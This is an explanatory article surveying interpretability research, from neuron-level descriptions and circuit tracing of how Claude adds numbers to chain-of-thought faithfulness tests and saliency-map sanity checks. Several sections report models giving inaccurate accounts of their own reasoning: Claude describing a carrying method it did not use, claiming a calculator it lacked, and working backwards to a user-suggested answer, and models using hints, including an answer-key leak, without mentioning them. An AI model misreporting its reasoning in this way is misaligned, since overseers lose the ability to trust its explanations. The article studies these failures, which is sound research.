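Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the OpenAI project's most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

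A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream *x*, one with its "gate" weights *g* and one with its "up" weights *u*, and multiplies them after applying a nonlinear function to the first:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the gate sum is 3, SiLU returns 2.86, so an up sum of 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and an up sum of −2 gives −5.7. If the gate sum is −3, SiLU returns only −0.14, and the activation stays close to zero for either up sum. The neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation. It adds its output vector to the stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so it makes sense to describe the two cases separately.

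Cammarata also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview with him. In another influential example, which he helped publish in 2020, the output of a car feature in the same network spread into several dog neurons. He and his co-authors thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

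Better evidence comes from networks he trained himself. Almost no neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret. After he added later improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. They didn't mix more unrelated concepts, as they should have if networks mix concepts because they run out of neurons.

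This experiment tests only one explanation for polysemantic neurons, that the network has too few neurons for its features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other explanations. Suppose a network has two neurons and two learned features, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The network has enough neurons, and the directions are perpendicular, yet the first neuron responds to both features. A network with enough neurons for its features could therefore still have neurons that are hard to interpret.

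### What counts as one job

The 90% estimate depends on which things a rater considers related. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call them unrelated. Cammarata calls this spread to related patterns recursive generalization, and thinks it accounts for most of the remaining apparent mixing.

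A determined rater can find a link between almost any two things, as the V shape suggests. As a randomised control, researchers could give raters passages that activate two different neurons, chosen at random, and count how often the raters still report one main job. If they often did, the 90% figure would mean much less.

The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be for the rater to count it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says including weak activations mostly adds related subjects like these. When he examined some sets more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He warns against treating any such number as precise.

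In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation in a given passage and which later ones use its output. They then group the passages by these connections, which relies less on a rater's sense of what is related, and call each group a "mode". One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most of the neurons they studied have a single mode, or one that accounts for the great majority of the neuron's effect, but they accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

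A neuron can also look very different depending on whether researchers examine its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is clear from its output, since the neuron adds the token "John" to the residual stream and the tool is called John the Ripper. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention the name.

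Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron that adds only one concept can still have more than one role. The neuron that adds "John" takes part in answers about both software and the Bible, and its activation alone doesn't indicate which. Researchers can probably use a neuron's output alone to predict what a model is likely to write next, but to detect a subject in the model's input, they also need to know everything that activates the neuron.

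### Switching off the weakest 92%

A model's computation will be hard to follow if hundreds of thousands of neurons matter at every token, even when each neuron is easy to describe. Tigges and colleagues therefore tested how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs at a time. Each MLP layer in this mixture-of-experts model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

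A few large activations will dominate to some extent even in random data. If the 4,096 activations came from a bell curve centred on zero, the strongest 320 would account for about 38% of the sum of their squares. A more informative measure is how much more concentrated the model's activations are than the same activations expressed in randomly chosen directions.

A 2.9% rise in loss could also hide important damage. If the loss was 2.0, it rose by 0.058, which lowers the model's probability for the right token by about 6% on average. Bushnaq argued in 2024 that an SAE's reconstruction might miss half of a model's learned features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Most tokens are easy to predict from common patterns, so a rare ability could disappear with little effect on the average.

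In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token.

| Family, without experts | Sizes tested (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
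| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose steeply. That number matters more than the share to anyone trying to follow the computation.

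The same group points out that the 92.2% figure excludes one expert in Goodfire's model, which is active for every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% of them was enough to stay within the same rise in loss. The correction weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because 12% is still a small share.

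The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to respond only to law, because they rarely process anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering program instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token.

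A model may need far fewer neurons for a single behaviour than for predicting every token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. It also found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises a related result from Cammarata's essay, that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. When an SAE copies neurons, it requires extra training and introduces reconstruction errors without adding much information.

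### How hard the tests of a description are

Tigges and colleagues also updated the OpenAI method. In their version, AI agents run experiments on a neuron and describe it in writing. A judge model then uses the description to predict whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. The judge is right 95% of the time when the alternative is random text.

Random text is an easy contrast because hardly any of it is about Colorado or anything similar. A judge given the description "places in the American West" might therefore do just as well as one given "references to Colorado". Passages about Utah would separate the two descriptions, as the word "Boston" did in the earlier example.

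A judge with high accuracy on such a test can also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of every thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but also flags about 5,000 in which it doesn't. Fewer than 2% of the judge's flags are then correct.

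A more demanding test asks whether the description can stand in for the neuron. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced its strong activations with ones that the judge estimated token by token from the description. They measured the result against a ceiling, the most damage that this kind of replacement could repair:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

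The average was 73%. If ablation raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and the ceiling is a loss of 2.002, the estimated activations reverse 73% of the 0.008 difference, which is 58% of the total increase. Even so, this is better evidence than a correlation because it gives most weight to the tokens where the neuron affects the output. Descriptions in the OpenAI study could score well by matching activations that had no effect on the model.

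The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons. But this test can't show that a description is complete, because a text full of references to Colorado would pass it without revealing anything about tornadoes.

All these results are better for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They say these have most of the effect on the rest of the network. The descriptions cover the other 94% less well. Each of these weaker activations may matter very little, but their combined effect could be considerable, and the rise in loss after removing them is an average over ordinary text.

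### The choice of text

A description of a neuron can fit every passage in one dataset and fail in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that activated a neuron most in several datasets. Within one dataset the sentences often had an obvious theme, but in another the same neuron seemed to represent something different. The same thing happened with directions that combined many neurons. One cause is that each dataset contains only a narrow selection of possible sentences. For example, the top ten sentences from a dataset about films will all be about films, whatever the neuron responds to elsewhere.

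The scoring example shows how large this effect can be. If the test text happens not to contain "Boston", the wrong description, "names of cities", scores 0.67 instead of 0.12 for the same neuron.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, therefore asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The post suggests several harder kinds of text, including nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and sequences with an invented pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which a sample of ordinary web pages will rarely contain. The post also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For a neuron that responds to Colorado when the text is about Colorado, this is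 not easy to meet.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Easily described neurons could still be the wrong unit of analysis if each contributes only a tiny part of a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable, because a researcher can follow several understandable routes to the same answer.

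They also moved a neuron's output to other layers to test whether neurons in different layers use the same code. Its meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This makes the contributions of neurons in different layers much easier to add up than if every layer represented "John" in its own way.

Understanding individual neurons is still far from understanding a model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* also reports the reactions of several researchers. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's claims little more than a hunch. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, since a researcher could know what every neuron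 responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an argument or a plan. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If neurons are useful units, they should help with practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple search program chose the neurons by the passages that activate them most strongly, their descriptions and what they add to the output. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features have given similar results, but neurons need no additional training.

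Adding a neuron's output vector to the activations steered the model about as well as trained methods did. A neuron's effect on the output may therefore be easier to describe than the full range of inputs that activate it, which also fits the "John" example.

Neurons were more useful for comparing two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. They also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The comparison is harder with an SAE because researchers have to decide whether a dictionary trained on the original model still describes the new one.

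### Putting whole activations into words

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's entire activation vectors rather than its single neurons. The program inserts an activation into the oracle's residual stream at a placeholder token, followed by a question in ordinary language, such as whether the text that produced the activation was positive. Training adjusts the oracle's weights until its answers match the known ones. Unlike a probe, the oracle can then attempt questions it wasn't trained on.

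This flexibility makes a correct answer hard to interpret. Suppose a model reads "The river that flows through the capital of Austria is", and an oracle receives the activation from the last token. When asked which river the activation represents, the oracle answers "the Danube". The activation may represent the Danube, or it may represent only Austria, and the oracle may have inferred the river from facts it learned in its own training. The oracle may also have guessed a famous river because it was asked for a river.

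Researchers can test the last possibility by swapping in an activation from a sentence about Egypt and asking the same question. If the oracle still answers "the Danube", its answer was a guess that didn't depend on the activation. If it answers "the Nile", it used the activation, but this doesn't show whether the activation contained information about the river or only the country.

To separate those two cases, the model under study must differ from the oracle in what it knows. For example, researchers could fine-tune it to believe that the Rhine flows through Vienna. An oracle that reads the model's belief should then answer "the Rhine", while one that relies on its own knowledge will answer "the Danube". Millicent Li and colleagues ran controlled experiments on this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) and found that descriptions often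 reflected the knowledge of the model writing them. They also found that a method could succeed on datasets from earlier work without any access to the activations, so good results on those datasets are little evidence of what the model under study represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders need a similar check, although they don't depend on a question. The prompt and the model's weights fully determine an activation, so a description that only repeats the prompt could allow a good reconstruction without describing what the model did with the prompt.

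The most convincing cases involve information that isn't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to have new biographical knowledge or harmful tendencies. The oracles recovered some of this from activations on text that didn't mention it, although they hadn't been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. The control is to ask the same questions about the original model's activations. If an oracle gives the same answers, it must have got the information from somewhere other than the fine-tuned model's activations.

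## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Language models will also describe their own computations when asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answered "95" when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method, in which one path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit.

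### Copying an activation between two prompts

Researchers who want to check an account like this look for the circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The basic tool is activation patching. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it on four open models, with pairs of prompts such as "226 − 68 =" (158) and "21 + 17 =" (38):

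1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one component at one token with the saved output from the other prompt.
3. Compare the probabilities of 158 and 38 with those in an ordinary run.
4. Repeat this for every component and position, and average over many pairs.

With *r* for the original answer, *r′* for the other prompt's answer, and *P* and *P*\* for the probabilities before and after patching, the effect of a component is

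$$E = \frac12\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

Suppose patching one MLP layer raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are 2 and 1, so the effect is 1.5. Ratios can exaggerate small changes, though. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 makes the first term 9, yet the model would still almost never answer 38.

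Only a few attention heads had a large effect. Each copies information from one number or from the operator to the last token, where the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues then replaced the activation of every component outside this circuit with its average, and the circuit alone achieved 96% of the full model's score. The score is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so this doesn't mean 96% of the answers were right. If the right answer is 158, with a logit of 19, and the model answers 157, with a logit of 20, it still scores 0.95. A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is unique, since several incompatible circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

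The choice of prompts also matters. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a search for an internal variable that records whether the ones digits produce a carry. In each pair of prompts, only one sum needed a carry. Patching the last token in the middle layers seemed to transfer the carry. But in these pairs the carry always occurred with a particular change in the answer's tens digit, so the patched activation probably contained that digit. The search failed completely with random pairs, which broke this link.

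### A graph of one calculation

Patching a layer shows that it matters, but not what it computes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method used to study Claude's addition. They trained a variant of a transcoder in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

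A "replacement model" is a rough copy of the original that uses these features in place of the MLP layers. The best one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict.

To study a single prompt, the researchers make the copy's activations and outputs on that prompt match the original model's exactly. They do this by keeping the original's attention weights fixed and adding error terms, which contain whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Because this method guarantees the match, the match isn't evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

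Fixing the attention weights and rescaling factors makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If the source feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ and its connection to the target *t* has weight *w*ₛₜ, then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{st}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Each *A* is an edge in the "attribution graph", and *h*ₜ is the target's total input. For example, suppose a feature for "ends in 6" contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to a target, a feature for "ends in 9" contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 2.5, and the features account for 2.2 of it. Error terms have no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace the remaining 0.3 any further.

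Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *N* is the table of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

A path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 therefore contributes 0.2. The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and the researchers group those with similar roles by hand.

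### Two paths to 95

The simplified graph for 36 + 59 has these main steps:

| Path | Features for the two numbers | Lookup feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Sum ends in 5 |
| Rough size | Near 30; near 59 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Sum near 92 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. The model gets the tens digit from this estimate of the whole sum, whereas the school method uses the carry from the ones. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a third path of intermediate precision.

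The lookup features are there because the network can't recognise a sum in one step. Before a feature's threshold applies, its input is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. For any such feature,

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model avoids this by first detecting particular pairs, such as 6 with 9 or 7 with 8, and then connecting them to "ends in 5".

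To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features of either number did the opposite. This is good evidence that the paths are separate.

The exact answers are harder to interpret. Without "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But without "ends in 9", it answered 91, when adding 6 and 6 in the same way would have given a last digit of 2.

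A list of academic references gave a clearer result. Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active too, although the text contained no addition problem. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and they published only some of the successes.

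The graphs can fail because they take the attention weights as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Error terms can also hide the computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell why Claude refused.

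The intervention checks are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually altered whole groups of features, at the layers where this had the largest effect. The graph's predicted influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of an ablation. When they altered the copy and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

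Features for addition are also unusually easy to label, because researchers can plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5" when they looked only at the passages that activated it. Researchers have no complete list of inputs for behaviour such as refusal, so similar mistakes there would be harder to notice.

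Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs for open models using a public library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released in *Circuit-Tracer*. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the same 10,000 sums. The activation for a number *a* is approximately a linear function of nine quantities, which are *a* itself and

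$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

Each period *T* puts the numbers on a circle, much as the months lie on one, and the extra term for *a* stretches the circles into a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by adding angles, like moving the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
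|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

For sums below 100, the circle with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart.

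To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they changed the first number in a sum and ran the model on the new sum. During the run, they replaced the activation for the new number with one calculated from the nine quantities for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. As a control, they patched in a helix fitted to the numbers in random order, and this did not restore the answer.

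In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for both numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers combine the two helices using an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that computation in the model.

### Narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Each neuron in the bag responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the logits of answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for good performance on each operation.

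They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts to which the rule applied, so a lower threshold or a longer list of rules would have produced more matches. Ablation gives better evidence. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts.

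Both studies tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation for their different accounts. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if the helix describes what the neurons read and the rules describe how they respond. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in the sum *s*:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-95)}{T}$$

If the neuron is active only when the wave is above 0.9, a period of 10 makes it respond to sums that end in 5, since the wave is only 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6. A period of 100 makes it respond to sums from 88 to 102, and again from 188 to 198, the largest possible sum. The helix's extra term for the number itself could separate these two ranges. The same helix can therefore produce a rule for the last digit and a rule for the rough size, like the two paths in Claude. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons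 with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

Waves don't describe everything, though. Ameisen and colleagues say the helix doesn't account for some of Claude's features, such as those that respond to numbers beginning with 9 or 95. Researchers also still disagree about whether the models have one general method. To settle this, they would need to know how the MLP layers produce the helix of the sum. If many neurons with narrow rules do this together, both accounts are right. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that adding angles may be only one of several methods a model uses. Both accounts come from models that read a number like 59 as one token. Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately, so it needs some additional way to combine the digits.

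### Explaining afterwards and reasoning beforehand

None of these accounts includes the step Claude described when it said it "carried the 1". Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in the conversation where Claude gave its explanation, and found the same features as before. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add in a different way. The model also computes the explanation separately, after the answer, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation uses the representation that produced the answer.

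A carry that a model writes down before it answers can affect the answer, because the model takes its earlier tokens as input when it writes later ones. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) divided written solutions to 101 longer additions into 5,598 pieces. In 405 of them the model recorded a digit and any new carry, and in 195 it added a carry from an earlier column, as in "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". These steps may well be part of the calculation. Claude's remark about carrying came after "95", so it can't have helped to produce that answer.

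Reasoning written before an answer, known as a chain of thought, can still misrepresent the computation. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues' graph showed it calculating the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. But for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator it didn't have.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph showed it working backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On the square root problem, Claude reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

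### Hints that models don't mention

Other experiments test for this kind of reasoning without looking inside the model. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biased prompts could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. It also cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

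Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions. The hints changed an answer to the suggested one 10,276 times, and another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It also depended on the type of hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
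| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend on the details of the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. Classifying the same responses differently raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons between models or hints within one study are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

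Which part of the output the researcher searches makes a larger difference. Reasoning models write a long passage of "thinking" before the answer that the user sees. With a simpler keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A model can also effectively settle on an answer early and still write out a long passage of reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that found this in some models by probing their activations.

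### Incomplete or unfaithful

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that no short text can list everything that influenced a transformer's output. In its main experiments with three small models, the standard test classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint. Each of these was then replaced with "..." to see whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of them in many settings, and for 60% in one. In those cases the model had used the text, but this doesn't show that the text described the model's reasons correctly.

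Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's opinion, the probability was close to 0.9 with 16 responses. They take this as evidence that the single responses were merely incomplete. But if each response mentions the hint with probability *p*, then

$$1-(1-p)^{16} = 0.9 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx 0.13$$

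Under this simplified assumption, a person who reads one response would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was a tag or a visual mark.

A further analysis found that a hint can affect a model's answer partly through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write different arguments, which might then change its answer. The arguments would be a real cause of the answer, but readers wouldn't know why the model chose them.

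### Predicting what a model will do

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much stated reasons help in predicting a model's behaviour, whether or not they describe its mechanism. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer, then guesses that model's answer to a similar question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

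$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation eliminates, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The gain was between 11% and 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease and income. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not infer from the answer.

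Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation was that with equal numbers it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on that explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again.

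Claude's account of 36 + 59 would do well on a test like this. Carrying the 1 gives the right sum, so an observer who believes the account will correctly predict every addition that Claude gets right. The account would help little in predicting Claude's mistakes, or in finding the features that someone would have to change to make Claude answer 98 instead of 95.

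## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

Researchers could compare Claude's account of 36 + 59 with a traced circuit, but the tracing methods need checking too, and usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. They can therefore test a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, or on one in which they planted the answer themselves.

### Heatmaps of untrained networks

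Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels. They recomputed the heatmaps after each step. If a heatmap depends on what the network learned, it should change.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works backward through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps no matter how many layers were random. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that needs no training.

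With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores almost immediately lost any relation to the original ones. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, as does the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input. The invented numbers below show this for the simpler method.

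| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Score, trained | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wing | 9 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 5.4 | −4.5 |
| Head | 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

If the heatmap shows only the size of each score, both versions show a bird.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

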